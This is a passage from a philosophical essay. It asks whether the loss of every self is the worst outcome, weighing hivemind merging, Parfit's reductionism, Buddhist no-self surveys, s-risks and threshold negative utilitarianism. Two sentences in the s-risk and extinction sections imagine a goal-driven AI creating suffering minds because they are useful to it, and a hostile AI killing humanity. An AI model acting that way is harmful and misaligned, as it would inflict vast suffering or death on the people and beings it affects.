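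They also argue that a single mind would be perfectly altruistic, because it would no longer distinguish between itself and others. But it would treat everyone alike only because there was nobody else to favour or neglect. A completely selfish mind in the same position would behave the same way.

One objection they consider is that putting the group before the individual has already killed millions of people, for instance under communism. They reply that communists wanted to end capitalism, not to create a single mind, and that much of the suffering came from forcing people to take part. That is fair, although a regime that wanted obedience might find the same technology very useful.

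Another objection is that nobody can validly agree to merge, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave is still there to suffer the loss of freedom, whereas someone who merges completely is not. They compare complete merging to voluntary euthanasia or suicide because it leads to "the death of the self", though parts of the person, including some of her capacity to feel, would continue. If people can consent to die, they can consent to this. But if merging is like dying, it is hard to see how it could also give people a longer life. They point out that companies can long outlive their founders, but that doesn't make the founders live longer.

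A hivemind in their sense could contain as few as two people, and they recommend trying moderate forms before taking an irreversible step. But suppose all of humanity merges permanently into a mind that is wise, happy and glad to exist. Every human being has then lost their self, even in the thinnest sense, because none is still a separate subject. Under the loss-of-self definition, the merger is absolute evil, even though it leaves a contented and very capable person. That person is not fully a free agent, because there is nobody else to recognise it as one.

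On the total view, whether the merged mind could make up for the billions of people lost depends on how much welfare one mind can have. If each of 8 billion people would have had a life worth 50, the merged mind's life must be worth 400 billion to match them. It may come closer to that than it seems, depending on how we count pleasures. If 8 billion connected brains enjoy the same song, there might be 8 billion pleasures or only one. When one person hears a song, both halves of her brain respond, but we don't usually say that she has two pleasures. If the same applies to the merged mind, the merger could destroy nearly all the world's happiness without making anybody sad. On the average view, if we compare only the people alive at the time with the mind that replaces them, a merged life worth 51 would be an improvement.

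Neither calculation shows whether the people who merged still exist to benefit. If they don't, the new mind's happiness does not compensate them. Some good things would also disappear, whatever the total, because they need at least two people. A single mind can't fall in love, forgive a friend or lose an argument to someone else. Arendt wrote that total domination tries to organise people as if all of humanity were one individual. She was thinking of prisoners who all reacted in the same way, whereas a merged mind might be endlessly inventive, but it would still be alone.

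Merging everyone into one happy mind seems much better than extinction, because somebody would still be thinking and feeling. But that mind seems a poor replacement for 8 billion people, unless they somehow survive in it.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Parfit's work on personal identity offers a way to describe how people could still feel but no longer be separate persons. He thought that a person's continued existence consists in an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental states, and that no soul or special part of the brain settles whether somebody is the same person. This view is called reductionism because it reduces personal identity to more ordinary facts.

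Parfit's most famous example is division. Suppose either half of a woman's brain could support her whole mental life. Her body is failing, so surgeons transplant each half into a different healthy body. Two women wake up, and both remember her childhood and intend to finish her novel.

The original woman can't be identical to both of them. If she were, they would be identical to each other, but one of them may soon be in Paris while the other is in Rome. Their claims to be her are equally good, so there is no reason to choose one over the other. It seems, then, that she is neither, and no longer exists. Yet if only one of the transplants had worked, most of us would say that she had survived. It is hard to believe that a second success could turn her survival into something as bad as death. Parfit concluded that the continuity of memory, character and intention, which both women have, is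 what matters, rather than identity.

The division of one person into two is the strongest challenge to the loss-of-self definition. If a self can end without anything very bad happening, the end of every self need not be the worst possible outcome. The challenge succeeds if a self is a separate thing that either continues or stops, but not if losing a self means losing the capacities of a person, because both people who exist after the division can remember, plan and reason.

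The drug, by contrast, leaves a single living body but breaks the chain that Parfit thought mattered, so his view gives us reason to regard what happens to the teacher on Wednesday as nearly as bad as her death. But her fear of Friday's pain counts against this. Parfit would have to say either that the fear is a mistake or that some of what matters survives in the body that will suffer.

Merging is harder to judge. If the merged mind remembers the teacher's classroom and still wants her pupils to do well, part of what matters has survived. But it also has the memories and aims of 8 billion other people, many of which conflict with hers. She wanted to see Lisbon, for example, but the merged mind already remembers living there from half a million people's lives. For Parfit, psychological connections come in degrees, so how much of what matters survives depends on how far her particular memories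 and wishes still influence the merged mind, which may be hardly at all when they are one share in 8 billion.

Parfit found his view liberating. In a passage that Danaher and Petersen quote, he says that he used to feel "imprisoned in myself", as if in a glass tunnel, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind. He became less worried about his own death and more interested in other people. He was consoled partly by the thought that some people would still remember him or follow his advice after he died. This consolation would be lost if everyone stopped being a person at once.

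The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the importance of persons without relying on a soul. She argues that each of us has one body and many conflicting motives, so we have to settle on a single plan of action and think of ourselves as the one who carries it out. If she is right, being a person is partly something we do, and it matters even if no deep fact underlies it. Danaher and Petersen reply that this need for unity depends on the limits of present technology, and that people who could share bodies might not have it. They also mention Galen Strawson, a philosopher who says he experiences his life as a series of short-lived selves. But Strawson has published a collection of essays about this, and writing one takes memory and planning.

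### Seeing through the self

Buddhists rejected the idea of a lasting self many centuries before Parfit. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) describes the Tibetan Buddhist teaching that everything is impermanent and that a self lasting from moment to moment is an illusion. On this view, we fear death and put ourselves first because we are attached to the illusion, so seeing through it should free us from both. If that is right, a humanity that had lost its self might be enlightened, which is nearly the opposite of absolute evil.

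But losing a belief in the self is different from losing the capacities of a person. A nun who no longer believes in the self still knows where she left her sandals, remembers what her teacher told her and can decide to spend the winter in retreat. Buddhists can call her a person in a conventional sense while denying that she has a permanent self. The schoolteacher on the drug can't remember or plan in these ways. She couldn't even become enlightened, since that usually takes long practice and she forgets each day's practice by the next morning.

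A Buddhist can therefore accept the doctrine of no-self and still regard the drug as a disaster. The definition doesn't conflict with the doctrine either, as long as "self" means capacities rather than a permanent owner of them. In a world of 8 billion enlightened people, nobody would have lost their self in any of the three senses.

Nichols and colleagues tested whether people who deny having a lasting self are less afraid of losing it. They compared Tibetan monks and nuns living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should.

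The monks and nuns took the doctrine seriously. Participants rated how connected they were to their future selves, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Across periods of a week, a year and five years, the average rating was 6 among the monastics and 79 among the Americans. All 60 monastics answered 0 for five years ahead, and 95 per cent of them said that they coped with the thought of death by remembering that no self stays the same over time.

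The monastics were by far the most afraid that death would destroy the self, though the researchers had expected them to be less afraid than the others. The second column of figures in the table comes from 1,585 participants, including 300 monastics, who rated statements such as that dying in a year would frighten them because it would destroy the self. For the last column, 1,181 participants imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or let a stranger with the same illness have it. The column shows the percentage who would keep the medicine even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years.

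| Group | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34 |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26 |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31 |
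| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | – |

The monastics' overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups, but they were more afraid of losing the self. The medicine question is also harder to interpret than it looks because, as Nichols and colleagues acknowledge, the monastics may have thought that they would do more good with six months than a random stranger would with five years.

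These results count against the view that people mind losing their selves only because they believe a mistaken theory of what a self is, since the people who had rejected the theory most firmly minded the most. The results don't prove that losing the self is bad, because people can be terrified of harmless things.

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monks and nuns sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. When someone remembers an experience, it seems to have happened to them, whatever they believe about the self. The researchers cite Milarepa, a Tibetan master whose autobiography describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones in the ruins of their home. Monastic training might also have undermined the idea of a self that passes from one life to the next, while leaving the feeling of being the same person within this life. Death would then threaten the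 only self the monastics still felt they had. Yet they believed in life after death at least as much as the other religious groups did. If this explanation is right, they must have expected an afterlife without feeling that they would be the ones to live it.

These results fit the Buddhist philosophers' view that argument can remove the attachment to a self that comes from doctrine, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate attachment. All the Buddhists in the study belonged to one tradition, and none of the participants was a long-term meditator, so the researchers suggest testing people with much more meditation experience. If such people were unafraid, they would have lost the fear while keeping their memories and their ability to choose.

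## People who keep their selves and suffer without end

Suppose a captor keeps all 8 billion people in agony and has machines that repair their bodies so that nobody can die. The pain stops for one hour each evening. A baker spends that hour talking to her son in the next cell about the shop they used to run, and dreading the end of the hour. She will always be a subject of experience and a person.

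If "self" means a subject or a person, the captor has not brought about absolute evil under the loss-of-self definition. He would do so only if he relented and let everyone die in their sleep, as most of them beg him to. If "self" means a free agent, one could say that his prisoners lost theirs when he locked them up. But suppose that, instead of a captor, an incurable disease causes the same pain and prevents death, and people spend their free hour electing councils, arguing about God and looking for a cure. They are still free agents, but they suffer as much as the prisoners do during the other twenty-three hours.

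Few people would choose to wake up in that world if they could die painlessly tonight instead. Mickiewicz (2026), in *The Shattering of Subjectivity*, notes that torture victims often write in their memoirs that they would have preferred death. These victims were comparing torture with killing, although Mickiewicz thinks the two are too different to compare. A survivor may later be glad to have lived, but the baker's suffering never ends, so she can't look back on it. If the baker is right to want to die, the loss of every self is not the worst possible outcome.

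### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The baker's world is an extreme example of what an s-risk could lead to. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes Tobias Baumann, who defines s-risks as scenarios with severe suffering that vastly exceeds everything on Earth so far. Another definition compares the suffering with how much we should expect in the future anyway. If people settled a thousand planets and each had as much misery as Earth has had, this would be an s-risk under Baumann's definition, but it might not be under the other if we already expected that future.

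The victims don't have to be human. A free and happy humanity might run its economy on digital minds that suffer, or the suffering might begin after humans have died out. Most s-risks therefore don't threaten everyone's self, and many don't threaten the self of any human.

Such suffering could come about without anyone wanting it. A powerful AI system with some unrelated goal might create minds that suffer because they were useful to it, much as natural selection has produced animals that starve. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering because it knew the other side cared, and then carry out the threat. Someone might also want the suffering, as a sadist would. Knutsson suggests that the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals is a basic risk factor, because a fixed population limits how much misery there can be. In the baker's world, though, the suffering never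 ends even though the population never grows.

One argument for separating s-risks from extinction risks is that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but does not by itself make that future better. People often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, which makes it easy to assume that a future in which humanity survives is a good one. S-risks and extinction risks also overlap only partly.

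| Future | Astronomical suffering | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone suffers for ever | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies painlessly | No | Yes |
| A sadist torments vast numbers for a century, then humanity recovers | Yes | No, on Greaves's definition, because the loss isn't permanent |
| A vast, happy civilisation in which a tiny proportion, but still trillions, live in torment | Yes | Not if the happiness outweighs the torment |

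*S-risks* (2017), a talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on such futures, includes a harder case in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. Anyone who sees this as fulfilling humanity's potential has to believe that the happiness outweighs the suffering.

People with very different moral views can agree that painless extinction would be better than the baker's world. On the total view, her world has a huge negative value. Someone with a person-affecting view can say death would be better for each person there. A further-loss theorist might regret the happy lives and discoveries that extinction would prevent, but the baker's world doesn't contain them either. The main dissenters would be people who think any conscious life is better than none, or that the species' survival matters more than anything else.

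The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. This difference in likelihood affects how much effort to put into preventing each, but not which would be worse.

### Weighing suffering against happiness

The disagreement begins when a future also contains happiness. Suppose 100 billion people will live if humanity survives, a happy life is worth 50, a life of torment is worth −50, and painless extinction now is worth 0. These values are invented and leave out what people alive today would lose by dying. The table compares the total view, a view that gives suffering ten times the weight, and a view on which nothing can outweigh a life of torment. The totals are in billions.

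| Future | Total view | Suffering counts 10 times | Torment cannot be outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is happy | +5,000 | +5,000 | Better than extinction |
| 1 billion in torment, 99 billion happy | +4,900 | +4,450 | Worse than extinction |
| 25 billion in torment, 75 billion happy | +2,500 | −8,750 | Worse than extinction |
| Everyone is in torment | −5,000 | −50,000 | Worse than extinction |

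If f is the proportion of people in torment, survival is better than extinction on the total view as long as

50(1 − f) − 50f > 0

which means that f must be less than a half. If suffering counts ten times, the condition is

50(1 − f) − 500f > 0

and f must be less than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If nothing can outweigh torment, one tormented person is too many.

The middle two columns are closer than they look. A total utilitarian who thought torment was ten times as bad as a happy life is good would value it at −500 and get the same results as someone who gives suffering ten times the weight. The −50 is probably too mild, since few of us would accept a day of the worst possible pain for one very happy day.

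On all three views, a future in which everyone is in torment is worse than extinction, so the counterexample to the definition doesn't depend on giving suffering special weight.

Knutsson considers two reasons for driving faster than normal, which puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk. It seems right to take that risk to get a badly injured man to hospital sooner and save him from chronic pain, but it would not be right to take it just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls this kind of gain a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad. Creating an extra happy person may also be a pure benefit, in which case it is hard to justify exposing others to a risk of extreme suffering for the sake of a larger happy population.

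The example is convincing about what drivers owe to pedestrians, but it less clearly shows which outcomes are worse. If a storm put the pedestrians at the same risk and gave someone else great pleasure, nobody would have wronged them, but we would still have to decide whether the pleasure was worth the risk.

### Suffering that nothing could outweigh

The strictest of the three views is called lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a name Ord coined. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which every word that begins with A comes before every word that begins with B, whatever the later letters are. Similarly, on this view, if a life falls below some threshold of misery, no amount of other people's happiness can make up for adding it to the world.

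Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" seems to support this view. Omelas is a splendid, happy city, but its happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept this when they find out, but a few leave for good. Readers admire those who leave, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that this is because readers think the child's pain outweighs the city's happiness, since leaving doesn't help the child. A better explanation is that those who leave refuse to take part in the city's use of the child. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction to a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, but would have to end to relieve it.

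He nevertheless shows that the view follows from assumptions many people would find plausible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives an example of a life that is only just not worth living: someone spends it in a stupor and sometimes hears a slightly irritating buzz. The argument has four steps.

1. Ten billion people in constant agony would be worse than any number of people who only hear the buzz.
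2. One life of agony must then also be worse than any number of buzzing lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, two lives of agony would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts step 1.
3. However many happy people we add to the world, the result is worse than adding nobody if enough buzzing lives come with them.
4. By step 2, one life of agony is worse than all those buzzing lives. So adding the happy people together with one person in agony is also worse than adding nobody, however many happy people there are.

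The argument also assumes that we can always compare two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen can't take giving up transitivity seriously. If unaffected people did make a difference, whether we should have children might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Giving up the assumption that we can always compare populations would help a little, since the conclusion would then be that happiness can't outweigh some large number of lives of agony, perhaps ten billion. But one estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28. The expected number of lives of agony would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of having one were less than one in a billion billion.

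That leaves steps 1 and 3. Anyone who rejects step 1 must say that enough people listening to an irritating buzz would be worse, or at least no better, than ten billion people in agony. Rejecting step 3 means holding that some lives are so good that no number of buzzing lives could outweigh them. One theory that supports rejecting step 3 gives each life two numbers, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The first number always takes priority. Suppose that a good life is (50, 0), a buzzing life (0, −1) and a life of agony (−100, 0). A trillion buzzing lives can't cancel out one good life, but three good lives outweigh one life of agony, because 150 is more than 100.

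This is perhaps the least problematic solution, but it needs a boundary between trivial and deep harms. If the buzz gradually grew louder until it was torture, some tiny increase would have to turn a trivial harm into a deep one, unless the boundary was vague. The solution also doesn't help the loss-of-self definition. If everyone's life is (−100, 0), there are no good lives to outweigh the bad ones, and extinction is still better.

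The strictest view has trouble with risk, which is some reason to reject it altogether. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one life of agony, it is unclear why any amount should justify even a tiny chance of such a life. A couple might then have to avoid having children because of a one-in-a-billion chance that their child would live in agony. Philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this, such as ignoring very small probabilities, but those proposals need a cut-off of their own.

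### Extinction as a relief

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone. Taken literally, this implies that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, however much happiness is lost. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that, on this view, it would be better if a weapon killed every human being instantly and painlessly, because everyone would suffer a little if they went on living. This would be true even if people were blissful and suffered only from an occasional stubbed toe.

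Popper later rejected this interpretation of his remarks. Mogensen explains that Knutsson has also pointed out a gap in Smart's argument, since killing only humans might leave more animals to suffer. But the view still implies that the painless death of every creature that can suffer would be an improvement, and many philosophers consider that reason enough to reject it.

A threshold makes the view less extreme, because minor pains such as stubbed toes no longer count against a happy world. But the view still implies that if even one future life will fall below the threshold, it would be better if nobody else were born. Mogensen considers this the view's greatest drawback. Crisp has some sympathy with the conclusion, according to the interview.

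Mogensen offers two replies on behalf of the threshold view. The first is to set the threshold so low that we can doubt whether anyone will ever have a life that bad. But it is hard to be confident that no one will if the future may contain 10^28 people, and a threshold low enough to exclude every real victim of torture would no longer capture what made the view attractive. The second is that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what we should do. It would be wrong to shoot a man with a painful illness who wants to go on living, even if his death would reduce total suffering, and killing everyone would wrong billions of people who want to go on living. There may also be reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on future people's welfare, such as those Frick and Scheffler give.

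The second reply gives a good reason not to build Smart's weapon. But it doesn't explain why we should be sorry if a natural event killed everyone just as painlessly, so anyone who thinks that would be a tragedy needs an objection to the ranking itself.

People who hold such views don't usually work towards extinction. The 80,000 Hours interviewer says they think it far more important to prevent futures in which someone deliberately creates as much suffering as possible. Compared with those futures, they see little difference between an ordinary future and an empty one. Knutsson favours measures such as moral improvement and preventing conflict, and thinks that attempts to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The views are therefore less dangerous than they sound, although they still imply that painless extinction would be an improvement.

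Mogensen answers two other arguments for the same conclusion. One relies on the common belief that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, while adding a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Since some future people will be miserable, it seems to follow that there should be no more people. But suppose Ann exists alone, with a welfare of 5. By the same belief, her world is no better than one that also contains Ben and Cara, with a welfare of 1 each. A third world, where Ann still has 5, Ben has −1 and Cara has 5, is plausibly better than the second, because the same people exist and Cara gains more than Ben loses. So Ann's world is not better than the third world either, even though Ben is miserable there.

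The other argument comes from David Benatar, who holds that any life with some pain is worse for the person than never existing, because people who never exist don't miss life's pleasures. He accepts that a painless life of mild pleasure is no worse than never existing. But a life with one period of great happiness and another of slight pain is surely better than that painless life, so it can't be worse than never existing.

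Mogensen suspects that extinction would be very bad, although these arguments should make us less certain. Many people who doubt this are thinking of how humans treat animals. He replies that our treatment of animals could change, as the near-universal acceptance of slavery did. An asteroid or a hostile AI system that killed us would probably also kill many of the animals. He suggests that concern for animals might at most justify voluntary extinction.

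These are good answers to worries about animals, but they hardly affect the threshold argument, because one life of agony would be enough to condemn even a reformed world. To resist it, we have to reject one of its assumptions.

### Whether pain destroys the self

The definition might still cover the baker's world if extreme pain destroys her self. The best-known argument that it does comes from the literary scholar Elaine Scarry. In *The Body in Pain* (1985), she argues that other inner states are usually about something, as when we love a particular person or fear a particular danger, but physical pain isn't *of* or *for* anything. She adds that pain drives out language, until the sufferer can only cry out as people do before they learn to speak. The book also describes, in a passage that Mickiewicz quotes, the "intense pain that destroys a person's self and world". In *On Evil, Pain, and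 Beauty* (2000), an interview in The Hedgehog Review, Scarry says that pain and creation are literally opposites. If so, pain attacks something like the power to begin something new, which Arendt thought the camps were meant to destroy.

The writer Jean Améry, whom the Germans captured and tortured when he was in the Belgian resistance, similarly says in another passage Mickiewicz quotes that someone who screams with pain under torture "is only a body, and nothing else beside that". Samar, a former prisoner of Saydnaya in Syria, told Amnesty International that starving prisoners thought only about food, not even about their families. Mickiewicz concludes that torture leaves the wish for the pain to stop but destroys the values by which people decide what they want to want. For example, a man who would once have died for his friends may no longer care what happens to them.

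Other testimony suggests that more of the self survives. The Argentine journalist Jacobo Timerman deliberately shut out memories of his life before prison because they made his suffering worse, so he could still plan and still knew what he was trying to forget. The Spanish writer Jorge Semprún felt under torture that his body had become separate from him and hostile to his idea of himself, so he still had one. Améry wrote that torture victims can never feel at home in the world again, but he could still analyse what he had lost. As with survivors of the camps, though, we have this testimony only from people whose torture stopped.

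Scarry's book is weaker evidence than these accounts. In a hostile review for the London Review of Books, the political theorist Judith Shklar complained that only a few of its pages concern torture and called them "at best misleading". Scarry also discusses a questionnaire that helps patients describe their pain with words such as "searing" and "pulsing", so people in severe pain can sometimes still use language. Pain therefore probably does not always destroy the self.

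But suppose the baker's pain is bad enough to destroy her self. Her world then counts as absolute evil only if "self" means a person or a free agent, because a subject of experience must remain to feel the pain. Scarry herself describes having pain as the clearest example of being certain of something, and Moore (1998), in a short summary of her book *The Body in Pain*, explains that torture reduces the victim's reality to an awareness of pain.

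If pain destroys the baker's self, the definition treats her exactly like the teacher who drank the drugged water and now enjoys her toast and her bath. Neither is a person any longer, and both still feel. If the baker's condition is far worse, the difference must be her pain, which the definition ignores. If pain does not destroy her self, her world is not absolute evil under the definition, and the counterexample stands.

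It is hard to claim that her self has gone, because in her hour without pain every evening she recognises her son and remembers the shop. She has kept the capacities of a person, just as a sleeper does. If we took the hour away, we would be discussing a different world, and the original one would still be worse than extinction.

Scarry's account of pain does not apply to grief or dread either, because these are about something. If the captor stopped hurting the baker and made her watch him hurt her son instead, she would suffer because she remembered and loved her son. A captor who wanted this suffering to continue would have to make sure she never lost her self.
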